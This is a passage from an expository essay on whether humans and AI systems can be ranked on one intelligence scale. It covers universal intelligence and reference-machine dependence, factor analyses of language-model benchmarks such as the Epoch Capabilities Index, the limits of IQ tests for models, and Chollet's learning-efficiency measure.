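It doesn't work for ranking agents. In the example, the order reverses even though no complexity changes by more than 2 bits. If complexities can change by up to c bits, each weight can change by a factor of 2^c, and A is certain to stay ahead of B only if its score is more than 2^(2c) times B's. If c is 2, A's score must be more than 16 times B's, but on the first machine it was only about 1.2 times B's. If c is 10, it must be more than a million times B's, and a translator between two real programming languages is much longer than 10 bits. Leads of that size are hardly possible, since even an agent that acts at random earns some reward in environments that reward every action.

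Legg and Hutter admitted in 2007 that the ranking of agents can change with the choice of reference machine. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple.

### A machine on which doing nothing is best

Eight years later, Leike and Hutter (2015) showed how large the effect can be. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, they proved that any computable policy, meaning any rule for choosing actions that a program could follow, can score arbitrarily close to the maximum if the reference machine is chosen to suit it. This includes the policy of doing nothing.

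Their proof relies on a special environment. As long as the agent does nothing, this environment behaves exactly like the usual weighted mixture of all environments. If the agent ever acts, it receives no reward from then on. Leike and Hutter call this "hell", and they call a set of weights that favors such an environment a dogmatic prior. A prior is the set of weights given to the possibilities before seeing any evidence. A computer can simulate this environment, so it belongs in the sum, and on some reference machine its program is very short.

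Suppose this environment gets 99% of the weight, the usual mixture gets the remaining 1%, and doing nothing earns 0.3 in the usual mixture. Doing nothing also earns 0.3 under the new weights, because the special environment treats an idle agent just as the mixture does. An agent that acts in the first round earns nothing in the special environment and at most 1 in the mixture, so it scores at most 0.01. An agent that waits before acting keeps what it has already earned, but it can't do better than an idle agent in the special environment, so it can gain only from the 1%. Therefore no agent, including AIXI, can beat doing nothing by more than 0.01, and giving the usual mixture a smaller share makes the possible lead even smaller.

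The same method can make AIXI look stupid. The AIXI that is best on one reference machine takes some first action. Another reference machine can give 99% of the weight to an environment where that action leads to no reward forever and any other first action leads to full reward forever. Under that weighting, this AIXI scores at most 0.01, while any agent that starts differently scores at least 0.99.

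A program that only predicts learns from experience when its weights are wrong, because the data arrive whatever it predicts. An agent may not, because it has to act to get some of its evidence. If AIXI starts with the dogmatic prior, it does nothing, to avoid the punishment. As long as it does nothing, all its observations are the same as they would be if there were no punishment, so they can't show that the prior is wrong.

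### No agent is at least as good everywhere

Leike and Hutter proved that every policy is Pareto optimal over the set of all computable environments, meaning that no other policy dominates it. So ranking one agent above another only if it dominates the other, which would avoid the weights, also fails, because no agent would rank above any other.

This is because a strong agent and a weak one would choose different actions at some point. An environment can lead both agents to the earliest such point, then reward the weak agent's choice forever and never reward the strong agent's. The weak agent does better in that environment, so the strong agent doesn't dominate it.

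Legg and Hutter had described an environment rather like this in 2007. A man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or no?" about each in turn, handing over the note if the answer is yes. By the thirteenth note an intelligent player will have learned to say yes, but the man plans to shoot anyone who says yes to the thirteenth. A less intelligent player who has not noticed the pattern may say no and survive. Legg and Hutter used the story to show that a more intelligent agent can be less successful in a single case. If the set of environments includes every such case, then for each environment where lower intelligence hurts an agent there is another where it helps, and no agent is better than another across the whole set.

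We also can't rank agents by using only the comparisons on which all reference machines agree, as mathematicians do with theorems about complexity. If two agents earn different rewards somewhere, some environment favors the first and another favors the second, and a reference machine can give almost all the weight to either environment. So the machines never all agree, and we couldn't rank even AIXI above an agent that acts at random. We don't get even the partial order found among animals. This result depends on including every computable environment, however bizarre, so it doesn't affect a claim such as Good's about a machine that surpasses people at all the intellectual activities people engage in, because those activities are a far smaller set.

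### What the no-free-lunch theorems add

Critics of a single scale often appeal to the "no free lunch" theorems, which David Wolpert and William Macready published in 1997. Roughly, they show that any two methods of searching for a solution do equally well when averaged over every possible problem, with each problem given equal weight. For example, if someone has seen the binary digits 0, 0, 0 and all sixteen four-digit sequences were equally likely at the start, the next digit is as likely to be 1 as 0, so expecting the pattern to continue works no better than expecting it to break.

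According to Legg and Hutter, some critics concluded from the no-free-lunch theorems that universal intelligence is impossible. They correctly reply that the theorems do not apply to their measure, because it does not weight all environments equally. They concede that someone might yet prove a more general theorem that limits how well any computable agent can score, but they knew of none.

The theorems show that, at least for problems of this kind, a formula can rank agents only if it gives some problems more weight than others. They don't show which weights are right. They also don't show that a person and an AI system are equally good at law or medicine, because real legal and medical problems are nothing like an equal mixture of all possible problems. The result about dogmatic priors is more serious for Legg and Hutter. It shows that unequal weights of the kind they use, in which every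 computable environment counts for something, can still put almost any agent at the top.

### Simple machines and the real world

One could object that a reference machine with a special punishment for activity is contrived, and that a simple machine would give sensible results. Legg and Veness tested this with a tiny programming language of eight symbols, to which they added an instruction that produces a random symbol. They generated random programs in this language, used each one as an environment, and averaged the rewards that different agents earned. Simpler environments automatically count for more, because a random process produces any given short program more often than any given long one.

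In trials of 100,000 rounds, the agents ranked in the expected order. From worst to best, they were an agent that acted at random, one that remembered only the average reward for each action, three versions of a standard learning method, and a program that approximates AIXI. In shorter trials the approximation to AIXI no longer came first, because it was slow to learn, but the other agents kept their order. The results were much the same when Legg and Veness changed the number of symbols in the environments from 5 to 2, 10 or 20, or made other small changes to the reference machine.

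This is weak evidence that an ordinary choice of machine gives unsurprising results. Legg and Veness tried only one machine and minor variations of it, and they still called dependence on the machine perhaps the most worrying problem with the measure. Their agents were also easy to rank, because several were more sophisticated versions of others and we would expect them to do better in most environments under almost any weights. A harder test would compare agents with very different strengths, like A and B in the table.

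Deciding which machines are simple is also difficult. A natural definition is that a machine is simple if other machines can imitate it with a short program, but this requires a reference machine to start from. Leike and Hutter consider a rule that the chosen machine and some standard machine must each be able to imitate the other with a short program. They object that this only moves the choice to the standard machine. The rule may not even exclude the machine on which doing nothing is best. If the usual mixture has a share of about 1%, that machine needs only about 7 extra bits to run programs written for the standard one. For the standard machine to imitate it, the program has to describe the standard machine, the share and the favored policy, and few policies are easier to describe than doing nothing.

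The physicist Markus Müller made another attempt in 2010. He considered a process that moves at random from one machine to another, and is more likely to move to machines that the current one can imitate with a short program. If the proportion of time spent at each machine settled down, it would measure how natural that machine is, without anyone having to choose a starting point. But Leike and Hutter report that the proportions never settle.

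A better reply is that the real world is not an arbitrary set of environments. Nothing in our experience suggests that it will reward us for doing nothing and ruin us forever if we act. Legg and Veness suggest that the best complex reference machine would closely resemble the structure of the real world, so that each challenge is weighted by how likely it is in reality. On such a machine, neither the dogmatic prior nor the environment designed to favor a weak agent would undermine the ranking.

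The drawback is that the weights then depend on facts about our world and no longer on mathematics alone. An ant and a lawyer also face different problems in the real world, so someone still has to decide whose problems count. That choice matters less when people and AI systems do the same jobs.

*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) makes a more basic objection. It supports relating intelligence to decisions in a wide range of environments but rejects Occam's razor as a reason for the mathematical definition. That reasoning does have a gap, because simplicity may be a good guide to which explanation of the evidence is true without being a good guide to which tasks should count most. For example, a doctor's ability to diagnose an illness is not less important because the illness takes longer to describe.

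### Attempts to avoid the choice

Alexander (2019), in *Intelligence via ultrafilters*, compares agents by election instead of adding up scores. Each environment votes for whichever of two agents earns more in it, however small the margin. An ultrafilter is a rule that fixes which sets of voters win. For any set of voters, either that set or the set of all other voters wins, but not both. Adding voters to a winning set leaves it a winning set, and the voters that two winning sets share also form a winning set. This makes the ranking consistent. If A beats B in one winning set of environments and B beats C in another, A beats C wherever the two sets overlap, and so wins the election against C. The result is a total order of all agents that act without randomness. With finitely many environments, one of them would have to be a dictator that decides every election, but with infinitely many this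 is not necessary. Mathematicians have proved that ultrafilters without a dictator exist but that nobody can produce one, so nobody can find out which agent wins. Different ultrafilters give different orders, which Alexander counts as an advantage because they may correspond to different types of intelligence. He does not think the method suits human beings.

Averaging over all reference machines instead of picking one still leaves an arbitrary choice, because someone has to choose the weights. In *Hierarchical Solomonoff Induction*, Young (2026) studies programs that predict sequences of symbols and proves that a weighted average over all the machines is an ordinary mixture that a single machine could also have given. But Young's method can adjust the weights to fit a set of data, and its average excess error shrinks toward zero as the data grow. If something similar worked for agents, experience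 could gradually replace the arbitrary choice. The data would still have to come from a particular collection of tasks, so the ranking would be for tasks of that kind.

Another possibility is for the agent to explore more. Leike and Hutter discuss an agent that deliberately tries unpromising actions often enough to overcome its initial weights. On average over time, its performance approaches the best possible, whatever the reference machine. This gives a standard of good performance that does not depend on the machine, but the standard is strange. The agent has to take actions that it expects to be extremely harmful or dangerous. It can also meet the standard by falling into an inescapable trap, since the best possible performance inside the trap may be very poor and very easy to achieve.

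Other researchers accept the choice and make it openly. *Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy efficiency of intelligent systems, calls universal intelligence "practically uncomputable" and replaces it with a finite list of tasks. A system's intelligence is then the weighted sum of its scores on those tasks, as in the earlier example of arithmetic and conversation. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) finds that a rival measure, by the AI researcher François Chollet, also uses a quantity that depends on the choice of machine.

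Legg and Hutter now use their own measure cautiously. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow human-level AI. The report treats intelligence as a continuum from human-level AI through superintelligence to AIXI. It bases this continuum on universal intelligence, but describes its use of the measure as "not literal". For readers who find the set of all computable tasks too broad, it suggests keeping only tasks of current or future human interest, though strictly limiting the set this way would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal. It also predicts that real systems may be far above human level at some tasks and below it at others, even if the score rises smoothly with computing power.

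Each reference machine has its own continuum, so a smooth rise on one does not show that there is only one. Two systems with different strengths may rank in a different order on different machines. Genewein and colleagues mostly avoid this problem in their working definition of superintelligence, which requires a system to outperform large groups of human experts at virtually all tasks of human interest. Such a system would rank above us under almost any weighting of those tasks.

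## Do the abilities of AI systems rise and fall together?

The choice of weights matters little when one system beats another at nearly everything. If AI systems that do better on one benchmark usually do better on the others too, most sensible weightings will rank them in roughly the same order. A single scale would then work well enough for AI in practice, whether or not one could work for all possible agents. Researchers test this as they do with people and animals, by giving many systems many tests and looking for a common factor.

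### How to extract a common factor

The data are a table with a row for each model and a column for each test. Scores are more spread out on some tests than on others, so researchers first rescale each column to have an average of 0 and a variance of 1. The first principal component is the weighted sum of the rescaled scores that varies most from model to model. The squares of the weights must add up to 1, since otherwise making all the weights bigger would increase the variance. Each later component is the weighted sum that varies most among those that don't correlate with the earlier components.

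Suppose there are three tests, and every pair correlates at 0.8. The tests are interchangeable, so the first component gives each a weight of 1/√3. The plain sum of the three scores has a variance of 3 (one for each test) plus 2 × 3 × 0.8 for the three pairs, or 7.8. Applying the weights divides this by 3, so the first component has a variance of 2.6. That is about 87% of the tests' total variance of 3. The formula given earlier for animal tests gives the same result, (1 + 2 × 0.8)/3. If every pair correlates at only 0.2, the share is (1 + 2 × 0.2)/3, or about 47%.

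Factor analysis, a related method, usually gives lower percentages because it counts only the variation that the tests share. It treats each score as the common factor multiplied by a number called a loading, plus a part specific to that test.

| Correlation of each pair | Share of the first component | Share of the common factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 33% | 0% |
| 0.2 | 47% | 20% |
| 0.8 | 87% | 80% |

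So percentages from the two methods are not directly comparable. Researchers often generate random tables of the same size as the real one and keep only the components or factors that are larger than chance would produce.

### The first studies of language models

Burnell, Hao and colleagues (2023), in *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities*, analyzed the results of 29 language models on 27 tasks. The average correlation between tasks was 0.56. Three factors, which they interpreted as comprehension, reasoning and predicting ordinary text, explained 82% of the variance. The statistical fit was poor, unsurprisingly with barely more models than tasks, but a method better suited to small samples produced much the same three factors.

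They found that models given instruction tuning, which is extra training that teaches a model to follow requests, tended to be better at reasoning (a correlation of 0.44) but worse at predicting text (−0.50). This would be odd if all the tasks depended on a single ability.

*Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) used a much larger sample from a public website. Ilić and Gignac started with 3,862 models but kept only the 591 most distinct, because many were slightly altered copies of others. Every correlation between the 12 tests was positive, and the average was 0.73. A general factor accounted for about 66% of the variance, compared with 40% to 50% in people.

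The factor is stronger partly because models don't get tired, so researchers can ask them thousands of questions, which reduces measurement error. But among tests with 52 questions or fewer, the average correlation was still 0.63. Another reason is that the tests were rather alike, since all of them used text and none measured spatial ability. Ilić and Gignac left open whether the factor reflects intelligence or only achievement, since a model may do well on familiar kinds of question because of its extensive training.

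Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto (2024), in *Observational Scaling Laws and the Predictability of Language Model Performance*, studied 77 models from 21 families, each a set of models of different sizes. The first principal component accounted for nearly 80% of the variance in the models' scores on eight benchmarks, and the first three accounted for about 97%. Within a family, the first component rose by roughly the same amount with each tenfold increase in training compute (the amount of calculation used in training), but some families gained more than others.

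They also used the components to predict results on other tasks, and accurately predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent from models weaker than GPT-3.5. This is better evidence than a high percentage, because the prediction could have failed. But they found that programming ability drove performance as an agent, so the success does not show that one general ability is enough.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

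The models in these studies are now obsolete, and so are many of the benchmarks. Researchers move on to harder benchmarks once the best models get nearly everything right, so models released years apart have often been tested on few of the same ones. The research organization Epoch AI addresses this problem with its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes the method and applies it to 179 models and 38 benchmarks, using 1,324 scores, about a fifth of the number there would be if every model had been tested on every benchmark.

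The method assumes that a model's score on a benchmark is

score = σ(α × (C − D))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. The function σ is an S-shaped curve that keeps the score between 0 and 1. A model whose capability equals the difficulty should score 50%. If α is 1, a model one unit above the difficulty should score 73%, and a model two units above should score 88%. A computer adjusts all the values of C, D and α until the predicted scores are as close as possible to the real ones.

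This allows comparisons between models that have never taken the same test. Suppose X scores 50% and Y scores 73% on an easy benchmark, while Y scores 50% and Z scores 73% on a hard one. If α is 1 for both benchmarks, Y is one unit above X and Z is one unit above Y, so Z is two units above X.

The scale has no natural zero or unit. *Frontier Lag* (2026) explains that Epoch AI sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and places other models relative to them. Epoch AI says the index now uses 41 benchmarks. Google's Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025, scored about 154 in Epoch AI's table, with a confidence interval of 151.5 to 158.4.

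The order of the top models is less certain than their scores alone suggest. The Decoder's *GPT-4's dominance lasted a year* reports that the leading model had changed 17 times since February 2024, and that the median stay at the top was about seven weeks. The uncertainty interval for Gemini 3 Pro's score is about seven points wide, a third of the gap between the scores of Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5. Some new leaders may therefore have been nearly tied with the models they replaced.

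Even so, a single number for each model predicts most benchmark scores fairly well. On benchmarks with more than 40 scores, it explained an average of 81% of the variation. The errors are partly systematic, since several of Anthropic's Claude models did better than predicted on a programming benchmark and worse on one that uses images, while Google's Gemini models tended to do the reverse. Ho and colleagues acknowledge that a single number cannot fully describe a model.

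The weighting problem also remains. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting a benchmark into two similar halves and entering them separately would make it count about twice as much, even though no model had changed. The index includes many tests of mathematics and reasoning, so it favors models that are good at them.

A difference of ten points is also hard to interpret. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the size of the intervals depends on modeling assumptions and a gain of 15 points need not mean the same thing everywhere on the scale. Epoch AI helps by showing what score a model at each level should get on each benchmark. Ho and colleagues also compared their capability estimates with time horizons, which the research organization METR bases on how long people take to do the tasks a model can complete. Capability explained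 85% of the variation in the logarithm of the time horizon. The best models had been gaining about 0.55 units a year on their scale, which corresponds to tasks about 7.6 times as long. This gives the distances some meaning outside the index, at least for tasks like METR's.

### What is left after the main component

Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* examines what the index leaves out. In the data behind the index, the first component explained about half the variance, and all its main weights were positive. The second component was barely larger than chance would produce. Models that scored high on it were good at agentic tasks but comparatively bad at vision and advanced mathematics. The five highest were all Claude models, hence "Claudiness", and the five lowest were all from OpenAI.

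Half is much less than the 80% that Ruan and colleagues found, but Epoch AI used more benchmarks, and they were more varied. Many scores were missing, so Epoch AI estimated them from the most similar models. That probably made the data look more orderly than they were.

Three studies published in 2026 differ on how much structure they find beneath the main factor. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (2026) reports a single factor among 156 models and 10 benchmarks. It accounted for 75% of the variance, and every benchmark loaded above 0.76 on it. The paper treats this as strong evidence of a general capability, but also as a sign that many benchmarks measure the same thing.

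Kearns (2026), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in earlier studies is mostly a proxy for model size. Across 19 tasks, the average correlation between tasks was 0.64. It fell to 0.48 after Kearns subtracted the scores predicted from each model's number of parameters. In an ordinary factor analysis, one factor accounted for 72% of the tasks' shared variance. In Kearns's preferred analysis, which includes size and rescales the scores to fit an S-shaped curve, two large factors accounted for 41% and 36%.

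However, when Kearns rescaled the scores without including size, the two largest factors carried 41% and 37%. So the rescaling, rather than the allowance for size, seems to have broken up the dominant factor. Size accounted for slightly less than half of the variation in the original factor. Kearns's results show that size matters, but also that the number of factors can depend on the technical choice of whether to rescale the scores.

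Krakauer (2026) looks at changes over time in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*. Among 19 models that took the same five benchmarks, the first component accounted for 90% of the variance in scores. Newer models tend to be better at everything, which alone would make scores correlate. After Krakauer removed the trend with release date, the first component still accounted for 77%.

He then subtracted the main component and found that seven of the ten remaining correlations were negative, with an average of −0.24. The subtraction itself produces negative correlations, so they need not reflect a trade-off between abilities. The main component is a nearly equal sum of the five scores, so each model's remaining scores must add up to roughly zero, and a model that is still high on one test must be low on others. Five tests that all correlated equally would leave correlations of −0.25, even if the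 models had no special strengths.

After Krakauer removed the main component, scores in competition mathematics correlated with scores on advanced science questions, and scores in school arithmetic correlated with scores in writing short programs. These two pairs also had the strongest correlations when Krakauer instead removed the trend with release date. This suggests some specialization, but the data cover only 19 models.

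The evidence is weaker for Krakauer's claim that the general factor has declined. On four benchmarks, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among eight models from March 2023 to March 2024, but 64% among four models from September 2024 onward. Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to establish a second factor. The newer models also scored close to the maximum on some of the tests, and correlations mean little when scores hardly differ.

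*ADELE technical blog* attributes such conflicts partly to the choice of tests. Psychologists took decades to develop tests that cover most aspects of human intelligence, and covering most aspects of AI intelligence may require different tests.

### Does a common factor mean a single ability?

A common factor can appear without any general ability. Godfrey Thomson argued in 1916 that human intelligence tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of separate abilities. Suppose there are five unrelated skills, and each of three tests uses four of them and leaves out a different one. Any two tests share three of their four skills, so they correlate at 0.75. The first principal component then accounts for (1 + 2 × 0.75)/3, or 83%, of the variance.

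Epoch AI describes two possibilities for AI. In a "deep" world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so improving it improves performance on all of them. In a "contingent" world, the abilities are separate, but developers work on all of them because customers want them all. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Epoch AI sees slight evidence for the contingent world in Anthropic's models, which did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics when the company concentrated on programming agents.

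The simplest rival explanation is that the benchmarks resemble one another. If so, correlations should be much lower between benchmarks of different kinds. Epoch AI found a median correlation of 0.79 between benchmarks in the same category, such as mathematics or programming, and 0.68 between benchmarks in different categories. The drop is modest, so resemblance within categories can't be the main cause. But benchmarks in different categories can still be alike, since most consist of short problems with answers that a computer can check.

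Tests based on ordinary work would be a better check. Naam argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that data from inside OpenAI and Google show AI completing much shorter tasks in ordinary work than extrapolations from benchmarks predict. If he is right, benchmark scores exaggerate what models can do in practice. But the models with the best benchmark scores might still be the best at ordinary work, so the common factor could extend beyond benchmarks. Testing this would require someone to rank many models on both kinds of test and compare the rankings.

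Model size and training compute could also explain the correlations. A larger model may do better on many tests because it has more general ability, but more compute could also improve many separate skills at once. To test whether differences in compute produce the correlations, researchers can check whether the correlations vanish among models trained with similar amounts of it. Kearns's figure of 0.48 suggests that they would not, though the number of parameters is an imperfect guide to compute because it doesn't reflect how much data a model learned from.

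Shared training data could have a similar effect. If all developers use much the same text, their models may differ mainly in how much of it they have learned, and a model that has learned more will do better on most subjects. Training models with the same compute on deliberately different data would test this. If models trained mostly on code were also better at history, that would be evidence for a general ability. Shared data would explain much of the common factor if each model did well only on the material it was trained on. Ruan and colleagues' sample included some models that specialize in programming, and the first component was still large, but those models also differed in compute.

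Developers also aim at the same benchmarks. A company will work on every test it plans to report for its next release, and a company with more money and staff can improve all of those scores more. Epoch AI suggests finding a test of something unusual that no developer has trained for and checking whether scores on it correlate with the main component. But outsiders don't know what is in the training data, so they can't tell what is unusual for a model. Benchmarks also get more attention when the best models do badly on them, which creates a selection effect.

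A developer could test this more directly by training a single model further on one skill and then measuring its other skills. In a deep world, training in programming should also improve the model's legal reasoning and its understanding of pictures, while in a contingent world it should improve little except programming. Developers already spend heavily on specialized training data for particular industries, which Epoch AI considers stronger evidence for the contingent world than Claudiness. But the spending isn't conclusive, because training on such data might still improve other skills.

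### Why the factor doesn't place humans

Even if AI systems have a single general ability, a factor that describes differences among them would not show where people belong. Likewise, a common factor within one animal species does not rank that species against others. In the invented example below, three models and a person take tests of factual knowledge and of understanding pictures.

| | Facts | Pictures | Average with equal weights | Average if facts count three times as much |
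|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 50 |
| Model 2 | 70 | 30 | 50 | 60 |
| Model 3 | 80 | 40 | 60 | 70 |
| Person | 40 | 90 | 65 | 52.5 |

The models' scores correlate perfectly, so one component accounts for all the variance among them. Each model scores higher on every test than the one above it in the table, so every weighting puts them in the same order. The person ranks first if the tests count equally but third if the facts test counts three times as much. A researcher could still calculate the person's position on the component, but its weights come from how the models differ from one another, which has no bearing on how much each test should count when comparing models with people.

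An ability that all the models have, or that they all lack, does not affect the factor. If every model scored zero on tying shoelaces, the scores would have no variance, so the test could not correlate with anything. Researchers would have to leave it out, although most adults would pass it. Similarly, the difficulty values in the Epoch Capabilities Index only show how hard each benchmark is for AI systems, and the order of difficulty may be different for people.

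## What can be learned from giving humans and AI the same tests?

Tests that only AI systems take can't show where people fall on a scale, so the obvious remedy is to give people and AI the same test. How much we can learn from the scores depends on why we want them. Someone who needs a document translated can give it to a translator and to a language model and keep the better version. Here the test is part of the work that needs doing. But nobody needs the number series in an intelligence test completed. We care about that score only as a sign of an ability that helps with other things, and it may not be a sign of that ability in AI, even if it is in people.

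Playing chess well is decent evidence of intelligence in a person, but it turned out to be poor evidence in a machine. Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, points out that nobody is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have a general ability to learn. Deep Blue beat Kasparov without that ability, because its engineers had done the learning. According to Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence*, people then paid less attention to chess when they discussed intelligence. That was reasonable, even though it looks like moving the goalposts.

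### When equal scores mean different things

A test has measurement invariance across two groups if members with the same ability can expect the same scores, whichever group they belong to. Without it, equal scores may reflect unequal abilities. Sühr, Dorner and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, explain the idea with a standard formula for the score on one question:

score = α + λ × ability + ε

The loading, λ, is how much the score rises per unit of ability. α is the score expected when ability is zero, and ε is everything else that affects the score, such as luck. If λ is the same in both groups, a given gain in ability produces the same gain in score. Comparing the two groups' levels of ability requires α to be the same as well.

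Suppose that, apart from luck, people's scores on a number-series test equal 20 + 10 × ability. Some AI models have practiced on thousands of similar questions, so their scores equal 70 + 2 × ability. A person with an ability of 5 scores 70, and a model with an ability of 3 scores 76. The test ranks the model higher although the person has more ability. It also understates progress, since a model whose ability doubles from 3 to 6 gains only six points.

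Researchers estimate the loadings for each group, as in studies of benchmark scores, and check whether the two sets match. Sühr and colleagues did this for a personality test in which respondents say how well "is inventive, finds clever ways to do things" describes them. Among people, the answer had a loading of 0.60 on open-mindedness, so open-mindedness explained about 36% (0.60 squared) of the variation in answers. In 100 runs of GPT-4, the loading was 0.25, so it explained only about 6%. But 100 runs of one model are more like one person answering 100 times than like 100 people, and we wouldn't expect one person's answers to vary as a population's do. Sühr and colleagues concede that treating a model as a population is disputable.

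*GYROval* (2026) reports a larger study, in which Meyer and colleagues compared 56 models' answers to 29 psychological questionnaires. These often include opposite statements, such as "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". People who agreed more with one kind of statement tended to agree less with the other, with correlations ranging from −0.69 to −0.82. Across the models, the correlations ranged from +0.61 to +0.81, so models that agreed more with a set of statements also tended to agree more with their opposites. Answering habits of this kind accounted for 81% to 90% of the variation in the models' answers, compared with 9% to 16% in people's.

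### IQ tests

IQ questions have right answers, so a habit of agreeing can't raise the score, but they have other problems when given to a language model. A large vocabulary is a sign of intelligence in a person because people learn words from a limited amount of reading and conversation. A model has trained on far more text than anyone could read in a lifetime, so the same vocabulary is much weaker evidence that it learns easily. Many IQ tests also ask people to repeat a string of digits after hearing it once, which shows how much they can hold in mind. A language model can refer back to the digits because they are still in its input.

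Practice also affects test scores. The College Board, which runs the SAT, an American college admissions test, says 20 hours of practice raises scores by 115 points, according to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025). A model's training may include more practice questions than any student has seen. According to *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026), the training data are too large for anyone to check how much they overlap with the test. If they overlap, a model trained on more data could gain IQ points without becoming more intelligent.

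Abstract pattern puzzles should suffer less from this. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker sees a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing and has to work out the missing figure. *A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* gives models the puzzles both as images and as strings of characters. It argues that both versions measure the same ability, because psychologists define this kind of reasoning as independent of the senses. But that definition doesn't guarantee that each version measures only reasoning. If a model solves a puzzle in characters and fails the same puzzle as an image, the image score probably reflects how well the model sees.

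These are reasons to expect that measurement invariance fails for IQ tests, though they are not statistical demonstrations like the one with opposite statements. If it does fail, an AI's score could lead people to predict the wrong things about it. GPT-4 scored in the top tenth on a simulated bar exam. People who do that well hardly ever invent court cases, so the exam doesn't need to check for it. But Sühr and colleagues mention three lawyers whom a judge in Wyoming punished for citing cases that an AI had made up. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (*Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, 2025) found a similar problem with human tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores of 17 models did not match how the models behaved in realistic tasks, and sometimes the relation was the reverse of what one would expect from the test.

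Some researchers think strict invariance is too demanding a requirement. *GYROval* describes a dispute about this among people who compare cultures, and notes that the human survey behind its own work does not have full invariance across human populations either. Failing to meet the requirement is therefore a matter of degree. Unlike a person and a language model, two human populations that answer a survey slightly differently still have nearly everything else in common.

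### Failing a test one could pass

Low scores can also mislead. Psychologists distinguish competence, an underlying capacity, from performance, what someone does on a particular occasion. A nervous student may know the material but fail the exam. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) traces the distinction to the linguist Noam Chomsky, and says the psychologist Chaz Firestone argued in 2020 that comparisons between humans and machines should respect it. The distinction matters for animals too, as with the elephants that did nothing useful with sticks.

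Millière and Rathkopf (2024), in *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation*, complain that AI researchers apply the distinction between performance and ability in only one direction. When a model succeeds, researchers ask whether it really has the ability or has only memorized the answers. When it fails, they tend to conclude that it lacks the ability. Millière and Rathkopf call this auxiliary oversight, because the researchers overlook other possible causes of the failure.

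The way a question is put can affect how well a model does on a test. Hu and Frank asked language models which sentence is better, "every child has studied" or "every child have studied". They also compared the probabilities the models gave to the two sentences, without asking a question. The models often did better on grammar when measured by these probabilities than by their answers. To answer, a model must judge the sentences explicitly and reply in the right format, which it may be unable to do even if it follows the rule when it writes.

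Unequal preparation can also make a comparison unfair. Lakretz and colleagues found that people beat language models at matching subjects with verbs in sentences with clauses nested inside one another. But only the people had received instructions, training and feedback on the task. When Andrew Lampinen gave the models a few examples first, they did as well as people or better, even on sentences with deeper nesting than the people had faced.

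Test results also depend on time to think. The agents in the simulated market calculated less accurately when they wrote out fewer steps, much as a student may fail at mental arithmetic but succeed with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experimental model that can repeat its internal calculations as many times as researchers choose before it answers. The model had to fill in what was too big in a sentence about someone who put glow sticks in jars and then needed larger jars. After a few repetitions it favored "jars", but after more it favored the correct answer, "glow sticks".

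It can be hard to tell whether a factor is separate from the ability being tested. Webb and colleagues found that language models matched or beat the average person at analogies between strings of letters. Lewis and Mitchell then found that the models did much worse with a scrambled alphabet, and took this as evidence that the models lack a general ability to reason by analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting positions, which models do badly without a tool. This defense is fair only if the failures go away when the models get such a tool. Otherwise it could excuse any failure, like the suggestion that elephants don't care about paint. Millière and Rathkopf want researchers to also look inside the models to find out which mechanism failed.

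They also object to "mechanistic chauvinism", the assumption that a model's success doesn't count if its method differs from ours. A model that had memorized a table of sums would not be competent at addition, since it would fail on any sum outside the table, but one that had learned a general method would be, even if no person adds that way. This is right about addition, but it doesn't restore measurement invariance, because a model with a strange method may be good at addition while its score is weak evidence of whether it could learn algebra.

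### Chollet's conditions for a fair comparison

Chollet thinks that comparing skill is a mistake from the start. A developer with unlimited training data can "buy" as much skill at a task as they like, so high skill need not show intelligence. He would rather compare how efficiently systems learn, and he sets three conditions:

1. The systems must be able to learn the same set of tasks.
2. The comparison must use a fixed level of skill, one that all of them can reach.
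3. They must start with similar prior knowledge, and the test should state what knowledge it assumes.

If these conditions hold, the more intelligent system is the one that needs the least experience to reach the chosen level. In simplified form, Chollet's measure is an average, over the tasks, of

skill × difficulty of generalizing ÷ (prior knowledge + experience)

where he weights each task by how much we value it. Suppose two systems reach the same skill on the same task, and both start with prior knowledge of 0.2. If one needs experience of 0.3 and the other needs 0.8, the totals are 0.5 and 1.0, so the first is twice as intelligent on this measure.

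By these standards, most reports that an AI has beaten people at something are not comparisons of intelligence. The third condition is the hardest to meet. Chollet accepts that measuring prior knowledge fully would be impractical, so he recommends comparing only systems that start with similar knowledge, such as the basic grasp of objects and numbers that infants have. A language model trained on a large part of the internet starts with different knowledge. It is also unclear how to count what evolution has built into the human brain.

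How efficiently a system learns matters if we want to know how it will cope with something new, but it matters less to an employer. A system that needed a million examples to learn to read X-rays, when a medical student needs a few thousand, may be less intelligent in Chollet's sense and still read them well enough to do the job.

### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that matches or exceeds a well-educated adult in the breadth and level of its mental abilities. Its list of abilities comes from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, which psychologists developed from a century of factor analyses of human test results. The list has ten areas, each worth 10 points, and a system that scores 100 counts as AGI.

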